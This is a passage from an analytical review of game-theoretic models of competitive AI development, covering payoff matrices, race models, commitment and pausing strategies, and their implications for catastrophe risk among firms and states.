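|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if one races | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 8% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player races alone | +4.5 | −12 | +4.5 | −12 |
| The other player races alone | −14.5 | −28 | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −8 | −25 | −20 | −30 |

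In the prisoner's dilemma, as in Grace's arms race, racing is always the best response, although both players would prefer mutual restraint. If only one player holds back, the chance of catastrophe falls from 8% to 5%, but that player is worse off because the rival keeps racing, with no competition for the prize.

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. As in the restaurant, each player's best response is to copy the other. Restraint by one side can reduce risk the most in this game, because a rival that sees the restraint and trusts it to last will also want to hold back, and the risk falls from 25% to zero. If the rival does not trust the restraint to last, the rival keeps racing and the risk falls only to 20%.

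Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player would like to race alone, but would rather hold back than race against a rival that is certain to race. If one side holds back, it prevents the worst outcome and cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, but it also rewards the rival, which has no reason to hold back too. Each side can gain by convincing the other that it will never swerve, so a country that announces early that it will hold back gives up its bargaining power.

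In the last game, each side does best by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither needs a promise from the other. A rival that races anyway must see the payoffs differently, so evidence about the danger may do more to stop it than an offer of mutual restraint.

The size of the penalty for coming second can also change the game. If it falls from 10 to zero, the stag hunt in the table becomes a game in which restraint is always best. If it rises to 50, chicken becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But raising the penalty can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because that would require a player to want to race when the other holds back, and a player who races alone does not come second.

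All four columns are based on the assumption that the two players are equally careful. If the chance of catastrophe is 8% when both race but 12% when a reckless rival races alone, the careful player raises the world's risk by holding back.

### Which game AI resembles

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good, which would make any arms-control arrangement unstable. In a later essay, the commentator Hunter Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI think building it and firing it are the same act. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

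A philosophy teacher replied in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post with a simple model. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, W the value of winning and D the loss from doom. If the other side holds back, building is worthwhile only when (1 − q) × W > q × D, or

q < W / (W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this level of risk and a stag hunt above it. Ash's 50% threshold is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

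How bad doom is relative to winning depends on what the winner gains. If the winner gained only wealth, the ceiling on utility in Jones's calibration with γ = 2 would make doom at least six times as bad as winning is good, and the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of about 14% or less. Longer life changes this, as it changed the planner's answer. A commenter on the post pointed out that for an individual leader, rapid success could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who thinks this way may still be in a prisoner's dilemma at a much higher risk.

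A larger catastrophe makes mutual restraint possible in the post but deters no one in Tan's paper, because the two answer different questions. Tan asks what a player should do when its rival is about to deploy. In that situation, building is also the better choice in the post's model unless doom is certain, because the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. The post adds the case in which the rival holds back. If Tan's players could also both hold back for good, the suicide region would be a stag hunt. With a catastrophe that means a loss of 20, this region covers prizes worth between 1.25 and 6.25, while prizes between 6.25 and 11.25 create a prisoner's dilemma.

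This also weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would do little to slow the race. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a disaster persuades both sides that the harm from a catastrophe would be 100 rather than 20. Neither would stop while the other raced, but their prisoner's dilemma would have become a stag hunt, so an agreement to stop could hold. Tan notes that RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* likewise found that cooperation can be stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference in their conclusions to RAND modelling the choice before a race begins, while Tan's players are already in one.

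### Reasons to doubt the prize

Another way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to show that winning is worth less than it seems. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) started from the payoffs that supporters of racing assume and revised them in two steps. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Racers' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
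| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lowered the payoff for the case where both race because AI could cause several kinds of catastrophe, and technical work on alignment directly addresses only one of them. A country might misuse an AI that obeys it perfectly, or attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. Preventing such disasters takes laws and agreements, which people cannot speed up at will. Racing also undermines safety research. If each generation of AI lasts half as long, researchers have half as long to study it. And a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer that cannot stop.

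The payoff to racing alone was lowered because the first country with AGI might not be able to dominate the rest. A small lead over competing AIs might not give that country a decisive advantage, though a large one might. Rivals could also steal the model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. A country that pulled far ahead by letting AI improve itself very quickly would run a greater risk of losing control of the resulting AI, and then no country would hold the advantage.

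With the numbers in the last column, racing is no better than holding back if the other side holds back, but it is still better if the other side races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a side does worse when both race than when it alone holds back. The middle column then becomes a game of chicken, and the last column lies on the border between chicken and a game in which restraint is always best.

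However, the risk argument leaves the payoffs unchanged when only one side races, even though that side could also lose control of AGI and harm both. Lowering these two payoffs would strengthen the case for mutual restraint but weaken the case for restraint against a determined racer, whose AI might kill everyone whether or not the other side holds back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. They considered such certainty unrealistic, because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In July 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment, staff who still moved between companies and countries, and the many advanced models that anyone could download. A year later, employees of the leading companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

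Players act on the prize they believe in, whether or not it is real. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on the same dilemma, argues that fear of irrelevance can drive a race if decision-makers merely believe that a nation or company without AGI would be permanently sidelined. The essay suggests that a different belief could offer a way out. If developers believe that racing makes them much more likely to lose control, they may value racing while others hold back no more than coming second, which moves the game towards a stag hunt.

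### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a selfish country would pause. In its model, two countries compete to build superintelligence. A country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but has no chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and in the main case the loser gets 0 even if the winner's AI is safe.

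Their formulas give the following results when capability largely determines who wins. The table states the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The right-hand column is for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

| | Equal rivals | Strong leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Stag hunt | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
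| Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

If two rivals are equal, a country that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning. Its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, so the size of the catastrophe affects its choice, unlike in Tan's model, where it cancels out. Because the improvement is small, a catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good before pausing is worthwhile against a rival that keeps racing.

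A strong leader has much more reason to pause alone. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62% if the follower keeps racing, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. Once the harm assigned to catastrophe exceeds 3.6, the follower's best response is to pause too. This is one of the clearest self-interested arguments for unilateral slowing, but it applies only to an actor with a comfortable lead.

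Pausing is easier when the loser has less to lose. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, perhaps because the winner's discoveries spread, the range in which equal rivals face a stag hunt shifts from 1.6–8.9 to 0.8–5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win shifts it to 0.8–2.2, because a burst of speed then gives a smaller advantage.

These results make pausing look better than it is, because the "pause" in the model is closer to pacing. A country that "pauses" goes on developing superintelligence, with complete safety, and can still win. A country that stopped work altogether would have no chance of winning, so its pause would leave the risk from an equally dangerous racer at 15%. The model also ends when one side succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own.

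Roussel and colleagues argued that governments' view of the harm a catastrophe would do is moving in the right direction, and cited open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But the model depends on the ratio of that harm to the value of winning. People who come to believe that AI will be powerful enough to end civilisation may also place a higher value on winning. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treated whether the conditions for a pause hold today as a separate question.

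Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, regards the prisoner's dilemma as the right description of AI development if each actor does better by racing, whatever the others do, and all prefer universal restraint to universal racing. Computer-checked proofs confirm that under these conditions the only equilibrium is for everyone to race. The proofs cannot establish that AI developers face such payoffs. The theorem does not apply if a developer would rather hold back when its rivals do.

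### Whose payoffs count

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace still held that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish actor. Grace's earlier TIME article listed what this depends on, including how much going slowly improves safety, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster.

A commenter on *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a player's only rational strategies are to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a player can also hold back and try to convince its rival that its restraint is sincere. The commenter also argued that people outside the race have no good outcome, since they end up at the mercy of either the winner or the AI.

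Grace made a milder version of this point in 2023, arguing that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. A company can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while its own country would gain from slowing every company down. Governments have private incentives too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledged that a US administration, which faces an election every four years, may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

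## Race models in which each developer chooses once

Developers usually divide their money, staff and computing power between speed and safety. Economists often simplify this by assuming that each developer chooses the split once, at the start, and keeps to it until somebody has built advanced AI. They can then calculate how the others would respond if one developer chose to be slower and safer. In most of these models, a single rival slows down too. With several rivals, the response depends on how large the prize is, and in some models they speed up.

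### Strategic complements and strategic substitutes

Two developers' speeds are strategic complements if each one's best response is to slow down when the other does, and strategic substitutes if it is to speed up when the other slows down. Suppose developer A cuts its speed by 10 units. If the speeds are complements, developer B might cut its own by 5, so their combined speed falls by 15. If they are substitutes, B might add 5, so their combined speed falls by only 5. If B adds more than 10, their combined speed rises.

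The response effect therefore lowers risk when speeds are complements and raises it when they are substitutes. Speeds are complements in a stag hunt and substitutes in chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, the response effect is zero.

Slowdowns are often complements when the prize goes to whoever is ahead. If A slows, B can stay ahead with less haste and spend more on safety. Slowdowns can be substitutes when the danger depends on the developers' combined speed and rises more steeply as that speed increases. If A slows, a little extra speed from B adds less danger than before, so B has less reason to avoid it.

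### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple race model that several later models extend. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

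Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 1.0 for the leader and 0.8 for the follower, and the hostility e is 0.5. If the leader chooses 40% safety, its score is 0.6. The follower can beat this only with a safety level below 20%, which gives it less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1, so overtaking is worth just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5, which is worth 0.2. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but it would overtake if the leader were any safer. The leader's safety is therefore the gap in capability divided by the hostility, 0.2/0.5 or 40%, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

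Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a leader that binds itself to be safer than this, but their rules determine what would happen.

| Leader's safety | Follower's best safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Leader | 60% |
| 50% | Just under 30% | Follower | 70% |
| 70% | Just under 50% | Follower | 50% |
| 100% | Just under 80% | Follower | 20% |

The follower becomes safer each time the leader does, because it only needs to beat the leader narrowly. The risk still rises in the second row, because the leader's restraint lets a less careful team win. The replacement effect adds 20 percentage points, the difference between the follower's original risk of 80% and the leader's 60%. The response effect subtracts 10 points in the second row, 30 in the third and 60 in the last, so in this example restraint reduces the risk only if there is enough of it.

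In the last row, the leader does as well as it did by winning. It values the follower's success at half its own, so an 80% chance of the follower's success is worth 0.4 to it, the same as a 40% chance of its own. But once the follower had settled on 80% safety, the leader could win by lowering its own safety slightly below 100%. The follower would therefore choose 80% only if it knew that the leader could not change its decision.

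The follower's caution depends on the strong assumption that every team knows how dangerous its AI is and takes risks only to win. Under that assumption, a team without rivals would choose complete safety. A follower that did not believe in the danger might win and keep its safety at 20%, which would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

In the table, the leader keeps its capability and uses its advantage to increase safety. But a leader that slows its capability research long before the finish loses part of that advantage. If the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 80% to 40%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, gives another reason to keep a lead. If the laggard is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

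*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, combines Armstrong's rules with Jones's growth model, in which a planner with log utility runs a risky AI for 40 years. A leader far enough ahead can run its AI for the same 40 years and still win. Currie put the necessary lead at 3.6 years of AI use, if the loser consumes 30% less than the winner. But this calculation omits the extra growth the follower would gain by running AI for longer to overtake. With that growth included, the lead would have to be about 29 years of use, which makes the planner's choice much harder to reach in a race.

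### Hostility, numbers and information

Armstrong and colleagues then assumed that each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is high, the most capable team usually wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and hostility is at its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
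| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in the first row because each team becomes less likely to win. A careless team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, but its gain from skimping on safety stays the same. Lower hostility reduces the risk in every case. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for two teams that know everything drops from 42% to 23%.

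More teams can also make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

The damage done by information depends partly on an absence of luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

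e^(m × k₁) / [e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)]

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less when they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply when they are close. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. A developer that announces a slowdown also reveals something about its position, which can lead its rivals to compete less or more.

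They illustrate the role of beliefs with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. When it learned in 1961 that this belief was wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that rivals respond to how fast they believe the other side is moving, so a developer that slows down while everyone thinks it is racing should expect no response. However, one case chosen as an illustration cannot confirm a model, and building many missiles is not the same as building them carelessly.

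Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, as it might if both states test dangerous systems during the race. If neither state knows its capability, hostility is 0.9 and both contribute equally to overall safety, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted. Each state's caution slows only that state, while part of the benefit now depends on who wins.

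### Why more firms can mean more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely. They found that conditional doom risk, the chance of doom if AGI arrives, rises when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. Total speed rises too, because the firms move part of the pool from safety to speed.

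A simpler race with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Each firm spends some share of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of arriving first is proportional to its spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI causes doom equals the share it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. If two equal firms spend shares a and b on speed, the first firm's expected payoff is

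[a × (1 − a) − a² − b²] / (a + b)

The first term is the firm's gain from a safe win, the second is its loss from causing doom itself, and the third is its loss if the other firm causes doom. In equilibrium both firms spend 20% on speed, so the chance of doom is 20%. If three firms divide the same pool equally, each spends 25% on speed, and if five do, each spends 29%. With more firms, each has more rivals to take the win from, and its safety spending matters less often because it is less likely to finish first.

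Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identified a critical market size, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even then, because they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Wioletta Dziuda put it. Suppose that a safe win is worth 10 and doom is worth −40. Reaching AGI first is then worth 10 − 50d, where d is the chance of doom, so its value is negative once d exceeds 20%. If competition among many firms raises d to 25%, the winner can expect to lose 2.5. But a firm that loses the race can expect to lose 10, because it faces the same chance of doom with no chance of the prize.

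This resembles Tan's suicide region, where players also deploy an AI they expect to lose from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that the number of competitors can push firms into that position. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is dean, noted that such firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

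Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional doom risk reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then have room to spend on both speed and safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm.

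### When a promise to go slower works

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that commits to a slower and safer course should lead its rivals to slow down too, if they believe the commitment, and all of them can end up better off. The same happens in the two-firm race with invented numbers, where each firm starts by putting 20% of its resources into speed and has an expected payoff of 0.20.

| Firm A commits to | Firm B's best response | Chance of doom | A's payoff | B's payoff |
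|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 13.3% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 12% | 9.9% | 0.18 | 0.52 |

When A halves its spending on speed, B can cut its own by almost a quarter and still win more often than before. If B didn't respond, the chance of doom would fall only to 16.7%. Both developers gain, but B gains more. If A cuts its speed spending to 5%, the chance of doom falls further, but A is worse off than if it had kept racing. Self-interest can therefore support a moderate slowdown in this example, but not a drastic one.

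However, once B has slowed to 15.5%, A could raise its payoff from 0.22 to 0.27 by returning to about 18%. B can foresee this, so A's promise is credible only if B can check what A does and A either cannot easily break the promise or would lose more than it gained by breaking it. B must also learn of the promise before choosing its own speed. A public statement alone does not meet these conditions. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research would meet them only if rivals could verify the wait and expected Anthropic to keep it after a competitor's next release.

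The response also requires B to take the risk of doom seriously. If B thought AGI was perfectly safe, it would put everything into speed whatever A did. The response is also weaker when there are more developers. If three firms each start at 25% and one halves its spending on speed, the other two reduce theirs only to 22.5%.

It also matters that A moves the resources it saves into safety. If a company slowed by giving up computing power or dismissing researchers, its rivals might take them on. The total pool of resources would then be just as large, but firms that were still racing would hold more of it.

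A cautious public project could take A's role. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored AI project that puts safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that such a project can improve welfare in some environments, though it would also add another competitor to the race.

### When rivals speed up instead

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how rivals respond when AI companies share the danger and compete for a commercial prize. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share throughout a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all. If none occurs, each company has a business worth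 B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. Companies that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

When one of several equal companies slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win. This makes them more cautious, because a likely winner has more to lose in a catastrophe. But a head start changes a company's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half. Three or more equal companies all begin below one half, so a rise in their chances also makes speed more rewarding. For a small slowdown among N equal companies, the rivals slow down only if

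Π / B > N × (N − 2)

This always holds with two companies. With three, it holds only if the prize is worth more than three times B; with four, more than eight times; and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. The result UChicago Harris describes, that competitors follow a credible commitment, therefore does not hold for every kind of race.

Gan's main case has three companies and a prize of three times B, which puts it exactly on the boundary. Rivals therefore don't respond to a very small slowdown, though they do respond to larger ones.

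| Share one company spends on research | Rivals' response | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all choose the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The lowest share would maximise the companies' joint payoff. A company that adopts it alone achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Most of this reduction would occur even if the rivals stayed at 50%. The risk would then fall from 75% to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each company produces a third of the danger. The rivals' cut from 50% to 35% delays their arrival by only about two months.

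These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose a 50% share. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value for that strength produces a 50% share.

### How the danger adds up

The models differ most in whose carelessness matters. In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, while in Gan's, every company adds to the risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed that the risk depends only on the most reckless player, because a catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restrained technology crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

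In one of Polborn's examples, two players compete for a prize, and a catastrophe would harm each of them ten times as much as winning would benefit them. The chance of catastrophe is 6.7% if having a technology that is 10% more powerful improves a player's odds of winning by a third, and 42% if it improves them about 17-fold. Players who fear catastrophe far more than they value winning can still take great risks when a small advantage is likely to decide the contest.

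If one of the two players in the milder contest limits its technology to half the original risk, the total risk stays at 6.7% as long as the other player does nothing. But the restrained player is now easier to beat, so the other's best response is to lower its own risk to about 4.9%, and the whole benefit comes from this response effect. Polborn's race also has an equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible, and nobody gains by holding back because the others keep the risk just as high. How much one player's restraint reduces risk therefore depends on how much risk the others are already taking.

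The effect of the number of developers on risk depends on these assumptions. In Polborn's example, the risk falls from 6.7% with two players to 4.5% with five, because one player's extra power is less likely to beat four opponents than one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the opposite for firms that share a fixed pool. In Gan's model, each company brings its own computing power, and total risk rises with every company added, up to the five Gan tested. A merger between developers could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

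Complementarity between two developers has more support. It appears in Armstrong's race if the leader can make a binding commitment, in Polborn's example and in Gan's model with two companies. But all three assume that rivals know the danger and count it as a loss to themselves. None covers a rival that believes the danger is small, although disagreement about the danger is one of the main reasons real developers choose different speeds.

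Safety improvements can also lead companies to race faster. Gan found that when safety research becomes more productive for every company, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Grace's case for slowing down relied on half of one side's safety work carrying over to the other. Under Gan's assumptions, shared safety work would still help, but by less than if companies' speeds were fixed.

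Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The first finding gives some support to the idea that one developer's restraint can encourage restraint in others. The second suggests that a developer that slows down may be tempted to develop unsafely once it falls behind. However, the participants were playing a game with no company or country at stake. They could also change their choices during the game, as can the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), whereas a developer that chooses once cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste.

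## Race models in which developers can pause and resume

A developer that slows down can watch its rivals and speed up again if they do not follow, so slowing alone is less of a gamble than in a race where each developer chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out when two companies in such a race that care only about profit would keep AI to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. The companies can do this if the danger is high enough, but over a wide range of danger levels, whether they do depends on what each expects the other to do.

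### When pacing pays better than racing

In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. At full speed, a firm gains one unit of capability per year. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate h of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This is a state risk, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier. A firm at the threshold can pace, which means moving at speed g to stay level with it.

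A firm's profits rise at rate a with its own capability and fall at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. If both firms race, their profits grow by a − b a year, and if both pace, by g(a − b). The firms discount future profits at a rate r. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year is worth 1 divided by the discount rate plus the hazard rate minus the growth rate. If the two firms start level on the threshold, each can therefore expect

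Both race: 1 / [r + h − (a − b)]

Both pace: 1 / [r − g(a − b)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

The left side is the danger that firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. Suppose that a is 0.5, b is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace, so the cutoff is a hazard rate of 10% a year. At a hazard rate of 15%, racing is worth four years of current profits to each firm and pacing is worth five.

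The danger may also grow as the frontier moves further beyond the threshold. In that case, h stands for the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the rising danger. Patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of the race.

A cutoff of 10% a year is very high. At a hazard rate of 9%, both firms would prefer to race together, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be 59%. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits and discount those heavily. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

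### Why a shared preference for pacing is not enough

Suppose the hazard rate is 15% and each firm has to choose once and for all between pacing and racing. One firm's payoffs, in years of current profits, are as follows.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This firm paces | 5 | 2 |
| This firm races | 10 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so passing the 10% cutoff is not enough to make pacing an equilibrium. Each firm must also expect its rival to respond if it breaks away.

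When firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress, if one firm breaks away, its rival can start racing before the first has built a lead. Breaking away is then worth 4 instead of 10, less than the 5 from pacing. This response makes pacing an equilibrium at any hazard rate of 10% or more. Below 10%, no threat can sustain permanent pacing, because either firm can guarantee itself a higher payoff by racing.

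Racing can remain an equilibrium above the cutoff as well. Consider a firm that is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If it paces for a short time instead of racing, it avoids the hazard h but gives up growth of (1 − g)a. It gains only if

h > (1 − g)a

This second cutoff is 25% in the example. Slowing alone costs a firm more than slowing together because the rival's progress keeps reducing the firm's profits. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazard rates into three regions, and faster safety research lowers both cutoffs.

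| Which strategies are equilibria | Safety at half speed (g = 0.5) | Safety at four-fifths speed (g = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 10% | Below 4% |
| Racing and pacing | 10–25% | 4–10% |
| Pacing only | Above 25% | Above 10% |

Some company heads talk as though they were in the middle region. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, and replied "I think so." Amodei agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Such remarks don't commit a company to anything, so they are weak evidence about what it would do.

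Cooperation between the firms does not necessarily mean safety either. At a hazard rate of 15%, both firms in the example can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing, so two firms that trusted each other completely might still choose some danger.

### When the leader slows first

Suppose one firm is on the threshold and half a year ahead of its follower. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after a year. The leader's payoff depends on what happens next, and the table gives it in years of the leader's current profits.

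| What happens | Hazard rate 15% | Hazard rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps racing | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| The leader paces for a year, then both race | 3.66 | 2.61 |
| The leader paces for a year, then both pace | 4.37 | 4.37 |

At 15%, slowing first is a good choice only if the follower will pace after catching up instead of continuing to race. At 30%, the leader gains from slowing even if the follower never slows, because the safe year is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

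The follower races during that year in both cases, so its racing does not show that the leader's restraint has failed. Its intentions become visible only when it catches up. While it remains behind, it adds no danger, because danger depends only on the frontier. If the follower slowed too, the leader would have to wait longer before the two could pace together, and would have less reason to hold back.

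A slowdown by the leader somewhat reduces the chance of disaster even if the follower ignores it. At a hazard rate of 15% a year, ten years of racing carry a 78% chance of disaster. Making the first year safe lowers that to 74%. This reduction is purely a timing effect, and the leader loses about 8% of its value to achieve it. If both firms continue pacing, the chance of disaster is zero.

A long lead can make the leader less willing to slow down. At 15%, a leader more than about 0.9 years ahead would rather race forever, even if it knew the follower would pace after catching up, because the wait would take too long and cost too much profit. Roussel and colleagues found that a strong leader has more reason to pause, but their race has a single winner, and a strong leader that pauses still has a good chance of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader loses profits for as long as the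 follower gains on it.

Delay also makes a pause harder to sustain. If two equal firms are already beyond the threshold at a hazard rate of 15%, they will pause together only if safety can catch up in just under a year. If safety needs longer, each firm prefers to race forever, because the danger continues during the pause while profits don't grow. Firms that would have paced themselves from the start may refuse to stop later. When the danger rises with distance from the threshold, a leader may even race further ahead before it pauses, so that its lead lasts longer.

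*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people played a somewhat similar game. In each round, participants could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Those who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often. Participants who chose it at the start were more likely to keep choosing it, which suggests that habits formed early in a race may persist after the reasons for them are gone.

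### What a firm can secure by pausing

When two firms are level on the threshold, either can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh showed that a firm can sometimes guarantee itself more by pausing first. If the rival then pulls ahead, it can still wait for safety to catch up and then pace. In equilibrium the rival must expect at least as much as this option is worth, which requires a good chance of surviving. Because a disaster would ruin both firms, the firm that paused has the same chance of surviving.

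If the two firms currently earn the same profits, the firm that paused can expect at least this fraction of its rival's payoff:

(r − a) / (r + b)

A better guarantee at the firms' next meeting makes pausing now more valuable, so repeating the argument raises the guarantee further. In every equilibrium, the guarantee also limits the probability of a disaster by any given date.

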